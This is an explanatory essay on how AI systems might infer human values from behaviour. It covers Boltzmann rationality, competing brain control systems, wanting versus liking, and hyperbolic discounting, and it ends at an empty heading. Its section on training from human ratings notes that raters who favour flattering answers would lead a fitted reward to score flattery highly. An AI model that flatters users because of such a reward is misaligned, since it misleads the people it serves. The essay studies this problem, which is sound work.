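# Human impulsiveness, emotion and goal revision as inputs to AI models of human values

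## Why would an AI need to model human impulses, emotions and changes of mind?

Value modelling means building a representation of a person's values that an AI system can use to predict or serve that person. Most methods begin with behaviour: what people buy, click on, ask for or do every day. But behaviour can be a misleading guide to what someone values. Suppose a woman smokes every day, wishes she could stop, and regrets most of the cigarettes. An AI that treated each cigarette as a considered choice would infer that she wants to smoke, and a household assistant that relied on this inference would reorder her cigarettes.

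In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) use the example of a smoker to argue that a model can predict a person's behavior well, including whether she will smoke tomorrow, and still fail to identify what she values.

In *Adult Smoking Cessation*, VanFrank, Malarcher and colleagues used a 2022 national survey to estimate that 67.7% of the 28.8 million American adults who smoked wanted to quit, that 53.3% had tried, and that fewer than 10% had succeeded. Roughly nine million smokers did not say they wanted to quit. Two people with identical smoking records may want opposite things, so an AI cannot assume that every cigarette is a lapse.

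### The vocabulary

Researchers who try to state this problem precisely mostly use terms from reinforcement learning, a branch of AI in which systems learn how to act from rewards. A *reward function* assigns each outcome a number to represent what an agent wants. In *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of someone in a garden who gets a positive reward for smelling a rose (though not a hundred times in a row) and a negative one for pricking a finger on the thorns.

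Each reward applies to a single moment, but a sensible agent also considers later rewards. The *expected value of an action*, or Q-value, is the action's immediate reward plus the rewards expected to follow it. With invented numbers, a cigarette might bring a smoker 2 units of relief now and an expected 5 units of harm later, for a Q-value of −3. Going without might bring her 1 unit of discomfort now and no harm later, for a Q-value of −1. Going without therefore has the higher Q-value, even though smoking has the higher immediate reward.

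Agents have to learn these numbers, and many do so using *prediction error*, the difference between the reward received and the reward expected. If the smoker expects 2 units of relief and gets 1, the prediction error is −1. An agent that adjusts its expectation by a tenth of each error would then lower it to 1.9. Neuroscientists also use prediction error to describe how brains learn.

A *policy* is the rule by which an agent chooses an action in each situation. The smoker's policy includes lighting up after coffee. The *planner* is the process that turns her reward function into that policy. A perfect planner would always pick the action with the highest Q-value, but human planners don't always do so, because people get tired, miscalculate and give in to temptation.

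Reinforcement learning derives behaviour from rewards, while *inverse reinforcement learning* observes behaviour, assumes a planner, and infers the reward function that would have produced that behaviour. In Russell's example, a domestic robot watches its owner make coffee and learns something about how much the owner wants coffee. In slides for their paper, Evans and colleagues justify inferring rewards, rather than copying the policy directly, on the grounds that the reward function is the enduring cause and the policy only its contingent effect. A copy of a smoker's policy is no use when her doctor first offers her a nicotine patch, because she has never been in that situation, but knowledge of what she wants would still apply.

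The values an AI infers from a person's behavior depend on how it assumes that person plans. If it assumes a smoker plans perfectly, it will treat her smoking as evidence that she wants to smoke. But the same behavior is compatible with a strong wish to stop if she plans well but yields to temptation.

### Why random error is not enough

Nobody in the field supposes that people always take the best option, so the assumed planner has to make mistakes. The standard choice is *Boltzmann rationality*, which borrows its formula from statistical mechanics:

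P(a) ∝ exp(β × Q(a))

Here P(a) is the probability that the person takes action a, and Q(a) is the expected value of that action. exp raises e, about 2.718, to the power in brackets. β, which is zero or larger, sets how reliably the person picks the better option. Dividing each result by the total for all the options gives the probabilities. The calculation below is for two options worth 1 and 2.

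| β | exp(β × 1) | exp(β × 2) | Chance of the option worth 1 | Chance of the option worth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 7.39 | 27% | 73% |
| 3 | 20.1 | 403.4 | 5% | 95% |

At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows without limit she stops making mistakes. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, criticise the formula but first acknowledge that this simplicity is part of its appeal. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, point out that it needs little data and carries over to new environments, and that other researchers have used it to build systems that help a person reach a goal the system did not know beforehand.

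Suppose going without is worth 2 to the smoker and smoking is worth 1, but she smokes on 95 occasions out of 100. No value of β predicts this behaviour, because the formula never gives the worse option more than a 50% chance. An algorithm can fit the formula to her behaviour only by reversing the order of the values. Under Boltzmann rationality, the logarithm of the odds between two options equals β times the gap in their value. Odds of 95 to 5 have a logarithm of 2.94, so with β at 1 the algorithm infers that smoking is worth 2.94 more to her than going without. With β at 3 the gap shrinks to 0.98, but smoking still has the higher value. Another year of the same behaviour would only make the algorithm more confident that she prefers smoking.

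Random errors tend to cancel out over many observations, but a systematic failing skews behavior in the same direction every time. A model that doesn't account for the failing will treat it as something the person wants. For this reason, Evans and colleagues warn against treating such failings as "unstructured errors".

The Boltzmann model has a second defect, which appears even when the AI already knows what the person wants. Laidlaw and Dragan describe someone who can walk to work by route A, B or C. Route B is the shortest and best, but for four days the person takes route A. If the reward function is fixed and known, the model still predicts route B with high confidence on the fifth day. It treats each day's error as unrelated to the last, but real people repeat themselves. Laidlaw and Dragan instead apply the same exponential formula to whole policies rather than to single courses of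 action, so that four days on route A count as evidence of a policy of taking route A. In a cooperative cooking game, their version predicted real players' behavior far more accurately than the ordinary Boltzmann model.

That improves prediction, but it doesn't show what the smoker wants. Laidlaw and Dragan gave their model the reward function, since everyone in the game is plainly trying to deliver soup. The smoker's reward function is unknown, and her consistency could come from either a habit or a wish.

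### Choices, preferences, goals and values

"She wants to smoke" is ambiguous. A *choice* is something she does, such as lighting a cigarette at eight this morning. A *preference* is a ranking of one option above another. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a "thin" concept because a ranking doesn't include the reasons for it. They point out that people use the word "preference" for at least three things: a disposition to choose an option, a liking for it, and a judgement that it is better, all things considered. The three usually agree when someone picks a pizza, but they differ for the smoker. She is disposed to take the cigarette, may or may not enjoy it much, and judges that she would be better off without it.

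A *goal* is an outcome a person is working towards, such as being a non-smoker by the summer. A *value* is something that gives her reasons to act, such as her health or keeping her word to her children. She can abandon the goal in a bad week and still care about her health as much as before, perhaps while looking for another way to protect it.

A reward function can stand for any of these, which makes it flexible but also causes confusion. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues find AI researchers using "reward" for the intrinsic desirability of a state, for a biological learning signal, and for a goal, as if these were the same thing. Some values are also hard to express as a reward function. A standard reward function scores each moment separately and adds up the scores. The value of keeping a promise depends on having made it earlier, so the total leaves that value out unless the description of each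 moment includes the relevant history.

### The case for modelling human psychology

*Human Compatible* (Russell, 2019) makes probably the best-known case for giving AI an account of human psychology. Russell later summarised the machines he wants in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. Their only objective is to realise human preferences, they start out uncertain what those preferences are, and their ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. They need psychology to interpret that behaviour because people are not perfectly rational. Russell told the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019) that mathematics would be enough if they were.

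Russell's main example is Lee Sedol, the Go champion who played moves that guaranteed his defeat by the program AlphaGo. An observer who assumed Lee was perfectly rational would have to infer that he wanted to lose, when he wanted to win but could not calculate the winning move. Russell thinks that everyone is in Lee's position nearly all the time. He estimates that a human life contains about twenty trillion choices of how to move one's muscles. For comparison, he imagines a computer running at the physical limits of speed and listing every possible sequence of English words. After a year, it would reach sequences of eleven words. People rely on near-term goals and standing commitments instead of comparing all the alternatives. While writing a sentence, for example, Russell considers how to finish it but not whether to burn down his house for the insurance.

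On the podcast, Russell also mentions departures from rationality that have less to do with calculation, such as short-sightedness, weakness of will, and things people do in anger and later regret. The book gives the example of a frustrated mother who slaps her ten-year-old and immediately regrets it. Russell argues that a robot watching her should usually attribute the slap to anger and a lapse of self-control, not to a taste for cruelty. To do that, the robot needs some understanding of what causes anger, how anger changes over time, and how it affects what people do.

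Russell therefore sets AI, psychology and neuroscience the joint research problem of understanding human cognition well enough to "reverse-engineer" behaviour and recover the underlying preferences, to the extent that they exist. People can do some of this with one another by using their own minds as simulators. A child who knows nothing about how minds work can still reason that if she wanted something, she would do just what her mother is doing. Russell argues that machines lack this shortcut. He also doubts that they will soon have a complete model of human cognition, so he suggests starting with the main ways in which people depart from rationality and studying how to learn preferences from behaviour that departs in those ways.

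Evans and colleagues had begun that programme four years earlier, with an algorithm that infers a person's preferences, false beliefs and biases together. They wrote about recommendation and preference learning, where errors are smaller than the ones that worry Russell but happen constantly.

Russell argues persuasively that an AI needs to model human impulses, emotions and changes of mind, but he says less about whether anyone can build one that does. The Go example is easier than it looks because everyone knows that Lee wanted to win, so nobody disputes that his losing moves were mistakes. There is no such agreed goal for judging the smoker's choices.

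### Systems trained on human ratings

Much of this literature is about a hypothetical robot that watches someone go about their day, but much of today's AI learns about people differently. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train chatbots, developers show people pairs of answers and ask which is better. They fit a reward function to these judgments, then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly.

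A rater's verdict is also a choice, though, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that the method relies on the same family of choice models. If one answer deserves a score of 1 and the other a score of 2, a Boltzmann rater with β at 1 picks the better answer 73% of the time, as in the table. Occasional mistakes will average out. But if raters reliably favour whichever answer flatters them, the fitted reward function will give flattery a high score, for the same reason that it gave smoking one, even if the raters would disown that tendency once they saw it. Recommender systems have a similar weakness when their designers assume, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say many do, that the item a user is most likely to engage with is also the one they find most rewarding.

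A chatbot can ask a smoker what she wants, which the robot in the kitchen could not do. It has also learned from an enormous amount of human writing, a fair part of it by people who regret smoking. Both help, but general knowledge about smokers does not settle whether she is among the two thirds who want to quit or the third who did not say so. Her answer to a direct question is also a form of behavior, influenced by her mood and goals at the time. And Evans and colleagues observe in their slides that people act on many preferences they cannot report in any quantitative detail.

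### Three loose links

Cognitive science and computational neuroscience have studied three things that make behaviour an unreliable guide to a person's values. The first is impulse, as when the smoker decides at breakfast to quit but smokes at noon because a colleague offers her a cigarette. The second is emotion, as with the mother's slap, or a quarrel that sends the smoker out to buy cigarettes. The third is goal revision, which means dropping, replacing or reweighting a goal. If the smoker stops trying to quit, an observer can't tell from her behaviour whether she has failed at her goal or decided against it.

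To account for impulses, emotions or changes of mind, an AI needs to know more than that people are sometimes impulsive. That fact alone rules nothing out, because any cigarette might be an impulse and so might any refusal of one. A usable assumption must work as a planner, giving a probability for each action as the Boltzmann formula does. It therefore has to specify when each effect occurs, such as how near the cigarette has to be, how long anger lasts, or what sort of setback makes people give up. It also has to specify how large the effect is for this smoker rather than the average one, because too strong a correction would make the AI mistake a contented smoker for a reluctant one.

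Finally, the AI has to specify which part of the behaviour is the mistake. Suppose a woman resolves every morning to quit smoking, then smokes every noon. She may value quitting and smoke out of weakness. Or she may enjoy smoking and resolve to quit because she has absorbed other people's disapproval. To choose between these readings, the AI needs a *normative assumption*, a premise about what counts as a value or a mistake, which observation alone cannot supply.

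## Does the brain compute one value for an option or several?

A woman who is full after a large dinner takes a handful of crisps from a bowl, although she won't enjoy them. An AI that models her as a single planner who makes random errors will count each handful as evidence that she wants crisps. Many neuroscientists think instead that the brain selects actions in several ways, which can favour different actions in the same situation. If they are right, an AI might be able to work out which process produced an action, and treat actions from some processes as better evidence of her values than actions from others.

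### Three ways to reach for a snack

*Pavlovian control* consists of built-in reactions to things that matter for survival and to cues that predict them. The sight of food triggers approach, whether or not approaching helps. A person can learn new cues, such as the rustle of a packet, but the reactions are few and innate. Dayan and Seymour, in *Values and actions in aversion*, describe these reactions as powerful but inflexible alternatives to learning that evolution specified in advance.

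*Model-free control* relies on a stored estimate of how rewarding each action has been. Suppose crisps were worth 1 unit to a woman on many hungry evenings, so her stored value for reaching for them is 1. Tonight she is full, and a handful is worth −0.2. The stored value stays at 1 until she eats, because there is no prediction error before then. If each prediction error shifts the estimate by a tenth of the error, the first handful lowers it to 1 + 0.1 × (−0.2 − 1) = 0.88. It would take about seventeen such handfuls to bring it down to zero.

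*Model-based control* computes an action's value from knowledge of its consequences. Reaching leads to crisps, and crisps on a full stomach lead to discomfort, so the value of reaching is −0.2 before she touches the bowl. This assumes that she already knows what overeating feels like. It also takes more computation, because planning several steps ahead means comparing many possible sequences of events.

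Experimenters can tell these processes apart in two ways. They can change what the reward is worth and see whether behaviour changes at once, as it should under model-based but not model-free control. Or they can arrange for an action to cancel the reward. The action should then stop if it is under model-based or model-free control, but persist if it is a Pavlovian reaction.

### Devaluing the reward

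*Learning, Reward, and Decision Making*, by O'Doherty, Cockburn and Pauli, describes the classic devaluation test. Experimenters train a rat to press a lever for one food and pull a chain for another, then pair one of the foods with illness. If the rat is working for a particular food, it should now do less of the action that produced the food paired with illness. Rats can do this, but after extensive training they tend to keep working for the food they no longer want. *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation* describes a gentler version, in which thirteen rats ate their fill before the test. After one training session they pressed less when full, but they soon lost that sensitivity with more training.

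The human version of the experiment resembles the example of the woman with the crisps. In 2009 Tricomi and colleagues had people press keys for M&Ms or Fritos, some for a single session and others for six sessions over three days. The participants then ate one of the snacks until they didn't want any more. Those who had trained longer were less inclined to stop pressing for that snack. But the result has not replicated well. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five failed attempts to induce habits in people, some of them repeats of this experiment.

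Even when people who are full do keep pressing, habit may not be the reason. *The evaluation of devaluation* points out that participants know that nobody will make them eat what they earn. They may want the snacks for later, think earning more counts as performing better, or press because they are bored. Someone who saves a packet of crisps for tomorrow is planning, and an AI that attributed this to habit would miss something she wants.

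### The two-step task

In *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) separated the two kinds of learning without feeding anyone until they were full. Seventeen people played 201 rounds each. In every round they chose between two Tibetan characters, which led to one of two coloured screens. Each character led to its usual screen 70% of the time and to the other 30%. Each screen offered two further options, each with its own slowly changing chance of winning money.

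The most informative rounds are those in which a character leads to its less likely screen and the player wins. Suppose character A leads to the pink screen 70% of the time and the blue screen 30% of the time, B does the reverse, and both screens seem to offer a 50% chance of winning. A player picks A, lands on blue, and wins, which raises the estimate for blue to 60%. A planner would now value A at 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 60% = 53% and B at 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 60% = 57%, so it should switch to B. A model-free learner should stick with A, since choosing A ended in a win.

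The players' choices reflected both model-based and model-free values. Daw and colleagues fitted the choices with a weighted average, Q = w × Q(model-based) + (1 − w) × Q(model-free), and converted the result into probabilities with the same exponential formula as Boltzmann rationality. The median weight on model-based values was 39%, and only ten of the seventeen players clearly showed the planner's pattern. The 39% is not a fixed fact about people. *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* notes that the original game gave players little incentive to plan, and uses data from a later version that rewarded planning more.

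Daw and colleagues also scanned the players' brains. They found that the signal in the ventral striatum, a region associated with dopamine and prediction errors, mixed model-free and model-based values in proportions that matched each player's choices. They had expected a purely model-free signal. This result, from the best-known experiment for distinguishing the two controllers, is evidence that the brain doesn't keep them separate.

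### When approach defeats its own purpose

Experiments with birds provide striking evidence of Pavlovian control. If a key lights up shortly before food arrives, pigeons start pecking the key, even though the food comes whether or not they peck. In 1969 Williams and Williams made each peck cancel the food. The pigeons pecked less than before, but they kept pecking and lost food as a result. In another experiment, chicks could not learn to run away from food when that was how to get it.

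Dayan, Niv and colleagues (2006), in *The misbehavior of value and the discipline of the will*, built a model of the pigeon's predicament. The probability that the bird holds back is

P(hold back) = σ( μ × [ (1 − ω) × (q_hold − q_peck) − ω × v ] )

Here q_hold and q_peck are the learned values of the two actions, which approach 1 and 0 respectively. The average reward the bird expects when the key lights up is v, and ω is the weight on the Pavlovian urge. μ sets how reliably the bird follows the stronger tendency, and σ converts the result into a probability. With μ at 5 and ω at 0.2, the bird learns to hold back about 95% of the time. With ω at 0.8, it holds back a little under 40% of the time, even though it has learned which action earns food. The urge also grows with v, so the more food the bird earns by holding back, the harder holding back becomes.

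Dayan and colleagues suggest that something similar happens when a dieter passes a bakery and buys a cream bun. A rival account, based partly on brain imaging of delayed rewards, holds that people have an emotional system that values only short-term outcomes. Dayan and colleagues think the controllers may have the same goals but differ in the actions they can produce. The Pavlovian controller mostly produces approach and withdrawal, which makes it look short-sighted. They cite an old observation of dogs with food on the far side of a curved fence. The dogs ran around the fence and ate when they were released far from it, but when released close to it they ran straight at the food and couldn't reach it.

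Nobody would infer that the dogs near the fence wanted the food less, or wanted something else. If the dieter's lapse is of this kind, an AI needs to model her planning as a process in which nearby food can trigger an approach that doesn't serve her values, without adding a second, greedier set of values.

### Wanting and liking

Kent Berridge, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, distinguishes "wanting" a reward from "liking" it, which ordinary talk of reward treats as the same thing. "Wanting" is the pull that a reward or its cue exerts on attention and behaviour, and "liking" is the pleasure the reward gives. In rats, researchers measure wanting by approach behaviour and liking by facial reactions such as licking the lips.

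*Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning* (Dayan and Berridge, 2014) bases its argument on an experiment that Berridge had run with Mike Robinson. A lever slid out of the wall with a sound, and then a device squirted salt water, about three times as salty as the ocean, into a rat's mouth. Another lever, on the other side of the cage, came before a squirt of sugar water. The rats nibbled the sugar lever but shrank from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

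On a later day the experimenters injected the rats with two drugs that imitate the brain signals of severe salt deprivation, a state these rats had never been in. Then they presented the salt lever again, without any salt. The rats went to it at once and sniffed, grasped and nibbled it almost as keenly as the sugar lever. They engaged with it more than ten times as much as in training. Their behaviour didn't change towards the sugar lever or towards a third lever that had never predicted anything.

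Every memory the rats had of that taste was bad, so they could not have been acting on remembered pleasure. A stored model-free value would also have been negative. Dayan and Berridge conclude that a Pavlovian reaction can be model-based. On their account, the lever calls up the particular outcome, salt, and the body's current state determines how valuable salt is. The experiment shows that present wanting can differ from past liking, but it doesn't fully separate wanting from liking, since some rats also licked their lips at the lever, a sign of liking.

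An AI that watches what people approach is mostly measuring wanting, which in a smoker may far exceed the pleasure of the cigarette.

### A hidden utility function?

In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with advanced AI, suggested that the three controllers might make human values easier to find. He was interested in *coherent extrapolated volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea that a powerful AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought better. One obstacle to this is that human choices are too inconsistent to fit any *utility function*, a consistent way of scoring outcomes, much like the reward function in the previous section.

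Muehlhauser reasoned that the inconsistency might come from three systems feeding conflicting values into each choice. The Pavlovian and model-free systems look like shortcuts that evolved because planning everything is too demanding. He thought that, on reflection, he might reject their values and endorse an extrapolation of the model-based system's. People may therefore have a "hidden" utility function, which their choices would reveal if the other two systems stopped interfering. An AI that adopted this function would ignore the full woman's reach for the crisps and act on her judgement that she has had enough.

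He presented this as a promising guess and said that nobody yet knew how the three systems combine, or whether the model-based one uses anything like a coherent utility function. Yudkowsky distrusted the answer because it was so convenient, and worried that someone would later find love and friendship in the two discarded systems.

The mathematics of planning gives that worry some support. *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions* gives the usual equations for the two-step task. The model-based value of a character is the probability of reaching each screen, multiplied by the value of the best option there. But the values of those options come from the model-free part of the calculation, which is ordinary reward learning. If the brain works like this, planning alone could predict where each action leads but would give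 no reason to prefer one outcome to another.

The salt experiment also poses a problem for the proposal. All the rats' experience of salt had been unpleasant, but a Pavlovian reaction drew them towards it when their bodies seemed to need it, and Muehlhauser's filter would have removed that reaction.

### Building values up from mammalian drives

In *Mammalian Value Systems*, Sarma and Hay (2016) start from the parts of the brain that Muehlhauser was inclined to discount. They suggest that human values can be informally broken down into mammalian values, human cognition, and several millennia of social and cultural evolution. For the mammalian part, they use a list of seven emotional systems from the neuroscientists Jaak Panksepp and Lucy Biven: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play. Each is linked to brain structures that humans share with other mammals, although the location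 of play is less certain.

An AI could use the list as a *prior*, meaning its assumptions about a person before it has observed anything. Sarma and Hay describe a household robot that correctly infers that the family cat is nutritious, but not that the family loves it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the owner is three times as likely to stroke the cat on any given occasion if she is attached to it. A robot that starts at even odds that she is attached needs to see her stroke it three times to reach odds of 27 to 1. A robot that starts at 9 to 1, because it expects mammals to form bonds, needs to see this only once. Needing fewer observations gives a robot that acts while it is still learning less opportunity to do something terrible.

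Sarma and Hay also hope that a short list of drives would help an AI identify the wants behind people's stated demands. They give the example of two friends who disagree over whether to eat Indian or Italian food. If one really wants spice and the other wants noodles, a Thai restaurant will suit them both.

The list is less useful for the case of the woman and her crisps. It covers the kinds of thing mammals tend to care about, but it doesn't describe how they plan, and it doesn't distinguish values from lapses. It includes both rage and care. In Russell's example of the mother who slaps her child, both systems are presumably active, and the robot still has to decide which one reflects her values.

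The science behind the list is also in dispute. Sarma, Hay and Safron, who made the proposal, acknowledge in *AI Safety and Reproducibility* (2017) that the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and others doubt that emotions are innate programs. Barrett thinks people largely construct them through social inference. Sarma and colleagues call for a focused effort to replicate the key findings before anyone designs an AI around them. In *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety* (2018), they offered a revised decomposition with a middle layer for human elaborations of the shared drives, such as storytelling and gift-giving. They called it one possible decomposition among others. That modesty is reasonable, because a prior only has to be better than starting from nothing, provided the AI can still unlearn it.

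### Are the systems real?

Muehlhauser's proposal requires a model-based system distinct enough to extrapolate from, not just a useful prior. Collins and Cockburn (2020), in *Beyond dichotomies in reinforcement learning*, doubt that such a system exists. They say the distinction between model-free and model-based learning has led to real advances, but they object to treating the two as basic parts of the mind.

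One reason is that model-free learning and planning can imitate each other. A model-free learner might treat "crisps when full" and "crisps when hungry" as separate situations and store a value for each. She would then leave the bowl alone as soon as she was full, as a planner would. A planner who forgets to update her goal, or miscalculates the consequences, will keep eating as if from habit. Collins and Cockburn also argue that both kinds of learning are built from smaller processes, some of them shared, such as turning a taste into a value. People who plan in the two-step task also tend to be goal-directed in devaluation tests, but researchers have had trouble finding a matching link between model-free learning and habits.

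The case for separate systems is still serious. O'Doherty and colleagues argued in 2017 that the controllers depend on at least partly distinct brain circuits, and that an animal benefits from having several. For example, a predator stalking its prey has time to plan, while the prey needs to flee immediately. They also argued that planning can help train the faster systems. Jeffrey Cockburn co-wrote both reviews, and their positions are closer than they first appear, since partly distinct circuits can share components. As recently as 2024, *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* described the two-system account of reward learning as the prevailing theory.

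This defence is probably good enough for prediction. The mixture fitted the choices in Daw and colleagues' experiment better than either kind of learning alone, and an AI can use it without settling what the brain's basic parts are. But a fitted weight of 39% describes a pattern across many choices, so it can't identify which of them came from a part of the person that she would disown.

### Does the brain store values at all?

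In *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, Hayden and Niv argue that the brain doesn't normally use values to choose. By "value" they mean a thing's worth on a single scale, a common currency in which the brain could compare an apple with an orange or an hour of free time. Both sides of the argument above tend to assume that the brain does choose this way.

Their alternative is that people learn policies directly. If four actions yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice, a learner that strengthens any action that turns out better than expected may end up with strengths of 0, 0, 1 and 0. It then always gets the most juice, but nothing in it records that the fourth action is as good as the third, or that the second is better than the first.

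Hayden and Niv cite an experiment by Palminteri and colleagues that fits this picture. People learned which of two options won more often, and separately which of two other options lost less often. Later they chose between the poorer of the winning options and the better of the losing ones. They tended to pick the losing option, although it was worth less. This makes sense if they had learned which options to choose and which to avoid without storing what each was worth. Recordings from neurons raise similar doubts. In an early study of supposed value cells, the cells responded less to an option when it was paired with a better one than when it was paired with a worse one.

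If Hayden and Niv are right, a reward function may not be the lasting cause of behaviour that Evans and colleagues took it to be. An AI could still fit a reward function to a person who had learned her policy directly, but the function would be the AI's summary of her choices and might not predict new ones.

Defenders can point to the value signals that O'Doherty and colleagues list in many brain regions. Hayden and Niv reply that such signals might reflect attention, the vigour of a movement or the identity of the reward, all of which tend to vary with value. The devaluation tests seem a stronger defence. A rat that stops pulling the chain as soon as its food has become repulsive can't be following a policy learned from past rewards alone. Hayden and Niv accept that the brain can calculate values when it needs to. But the rat only has to register that this food is now bad, which doesn't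 require a score for everything else it might want, as a hidden utility function roughly would.

### Reading the brain from behaviour

Steven Byrnes argues more generally, in *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, that it is very hard to infer the algorithm in an animal's brain from its behaviour. He compares the salt experiment with one by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine that seems to contradict it. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. When tested later while thirsty, they pressed the lever no more than they pulled the chain. Only rats that had already drunk sugar water while thirsty favoured the lever, whereas the rats in the salt experiment had needed no comparable experience.

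Byrnes attributes this to innate rules in the hypothalamus and brainstem, such as "if short of salt and about to taste salt, this is good". These rules respond to predictions of what is about to happen to the body, and such predictions fade over a few seconds or a few intervening steps. The salt arrived as soon as the lever withdrew, whereas the thirsty rats first had to press a lever, walk to a dispenser and open a flap. He objects to Dayan and Berridge's use of "model-based" for the salt rats because it groups an innate rule with learned knowledge of the world.

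He concedes that there are other possible explanations. Salt and sugar water may simply differ, or the salt rats may have been slightly short of salt at some point in their lives and learned from their feed. He would rather rely on studies that trace connections between neurons, or stimulate or destroy particular neurons.

Byrnes discusses a result that bears directly on Muehlhauser's proposal. Rats that had learned to press a lever for food while hungry kept pressing it eagerly when they were full, but rarely opened the flap to get the food. On his reading, the learned value of the lever was out of date, and an innate reaction corrected it once the food was close. People may do the same when they walk to the kitchen for crisps and lose interest on opening the packet. An AI that trusted the plan and dismissed the reaction as a primitive reflex would conclude that they wanted the crisps.

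## Why do people choose a smaller reward now over a larger one later?

A cigarette brings relief within seconds, but most of its harm comes years later. Researchers call choosing a smaller, sooner reward over a larger, later one *impulsive choice*. Pavlovian control may explain some of this, since a cigarette within reach can trigger a reaction that a distant benefit cannot. But people also choose less money sooner when both sums are only numbers on a screen. An AI needs a *discount function*, which describes how a reward loses weight as its delay grows, to predict such choices. To learn anything about people's values from them, it also needs an explanation of why delay reduces that weight.

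### Three discount functions

The traditional assumption in economics is *exponential* discounting, in which a reward loses the same proportion of its value with every day of delay:

value = amount × exp(−r × delay)

An exponential discounter never changes her mind merely because time has passed. Suppose a woman can have 50 now or 80 in five days, and r is 0.139 per day, which means a reward loses half its value with every five days of delay. The 80 is worth 40 to her, so she takes the 50. If both rewards were 20 days further off, their values would halve four more times, to 3.1 for the 50 and 2.5 for the 80, and she would still choose the 50.

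In *hyperbolic* discounting, each extra day matters less than the one before:

value = amount / (1 + k × delay)

A larger k means steeper discounting. With k at 0.2 per day, 80 in five days is again worth 40, so the woman again takes the 50. But her choice now depends on how far away the two rewards are.

| Days until the 50 | Value of the 50 | Value of the 80, due five days later |
|---|---|---|
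| 20 | 10 | 13.3 |
| 10 | 16.7 | 20 |
| 5 | 25 | 26.7 |
| 0 | 50 | 40 |

Twenty days ahead, she plans to wait for the 80. Three and a third days before the 50 is due, she values both rewards equally, at 30, and from then on she prefers the 50. This is a *preference reversal*, a switch from the later, larger reward to the sooner, smaller one as both draw near.

*Quasi-hyperbolic* discounting produces reversals in a different way. A reward available now keeps its full value, while any later reward is worth

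value = amount × β × δ^delay

Here β, a number between 0 and 1, is a flat penalty on any reward that isn't immediate, and δ is an ordinary exponential discount. With β at 0.5 and δ at 0.99 per day, 80 in five days is worth 38, so the woman takes 50 now. If both rewards are 20 days further off, the 50 is worth 20.4 and the 80 is worth 31.1, so she prefers the 80 and keeps preferring it until the 50 becomes available. An AI that reminded her of her plan would need to do so at that moment, whereas under the hyperbolic function it would need to start more than three days earlier.

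The evidence against a constant discount rate is strong. *How Costs Influence Decision Values for Mixed Outcomes* (Talmi and Pine, 2012) describes an experiment in which the economist Richard Thaler asked people how much money they would want later in place of $15 now. The median answers were $20 in a month, $50 in a year and $100 in ten years. These imply annual discount rates of 345%, 120% and 19%. A hyperbola with a single k does not fit the three answers either, because k would have to fall from 4 per year over the month to about 0.6 per year over the decade. The hyperbola is an approximation, though usually a better one than the exponential.

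People also discount small sums more steeply than large ones. Over a year's delay, Thaler's participants discounted $60 by 39% and $4,000 by 29%. An AI that estimated a woman's k from her choices about small sums would therefore tend to overestimate her impatience about her pension.

Adding Boltzmann rationality to a discount function gives a planner, and researchers routinely fit such planners to people's behaviour. But the discount parameter k only describes how someone chooses, and many different causes could produce the same value.

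### One valuation or two

Since the quasi-hyperbolic function has one parameter for immediacy and another for ordinary delay, perhaps the brain has a system for each. In 2004 a team of psychologists and economists tested this by scanning the brains of fourteen people while they chose between pairs of payments. The payments ranged from $5 to $40 and were due between the same day and six weeks later. The larger payment in each pair came at least two weeks after the smaller. Each participant received one of the payments they had chosen, picked at random.

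In a brain-imaging study, people chose between a smaller payment sooner and a larger one later. The ventral striatum and parts of the medial prefrontal cortex were more active when one of the payments was available that day than when both were in the future. Lateral prefrontal and parietal regions were active during every choice, whatever the delays. When people turned down money available that day, these regions were more active than the striatal and medial prefrontal areas. The researchers concluded that an impatient system competes with a patient one. *Framing as a mechanism to overcome the temptation of bad habits*, a 2025 review, describes the study as the first to use brain imaging on people making such choices.

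A simpler explanation is that a region registering overall value would also respond more strongly to money available today, because that money is usually worth more to the person choosing. Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher, in *The Neural Correlates of Subjective Value During Intertemporal Choice* (2007), used each person's choices to estimate how much they valued each delayed sum. Activity in the ventral striatum, medial prefrontal cortex and posterior cingulate cortex followed those estimates. A system that responded only to immediate rewards would not be expected to track the value of delayed ones. Hayden and Niv's warning that such signals may reflect attention also applies here.

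If the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) belonged to an impatient system, damage to it should make people more patient. *The role of ventromedial prefrontal cortex in reward valuation and future thinking* (Ciaramelli, De Luca and colleagues, 2021) compared twelve patients who had vmPFC damage with 41 healthy people. Participants chose between hypothetical sums with delays of up to ten years, and the later sum was either small (€80 or $100) or large (€1,500 or $2,000).

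The healthy participants were more willing to wait for large sums than for small ones, as people usually are. The patients discounted both at about the same rate, so they were more impatient than the healthy participants about large sums but not detectably different about small ones. This result counts against placing an impatient system in the vmPFC. It fits better with the view that the region helps work out what a reward is worth, and that patients therefore do not register how much more they would gain by waiting for a large sum. Other studies have found steep discounting in such patients for small sums too, though over shorter delays, so the exact pattern is uncertain.

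### Self-control in the prefrontal cortex

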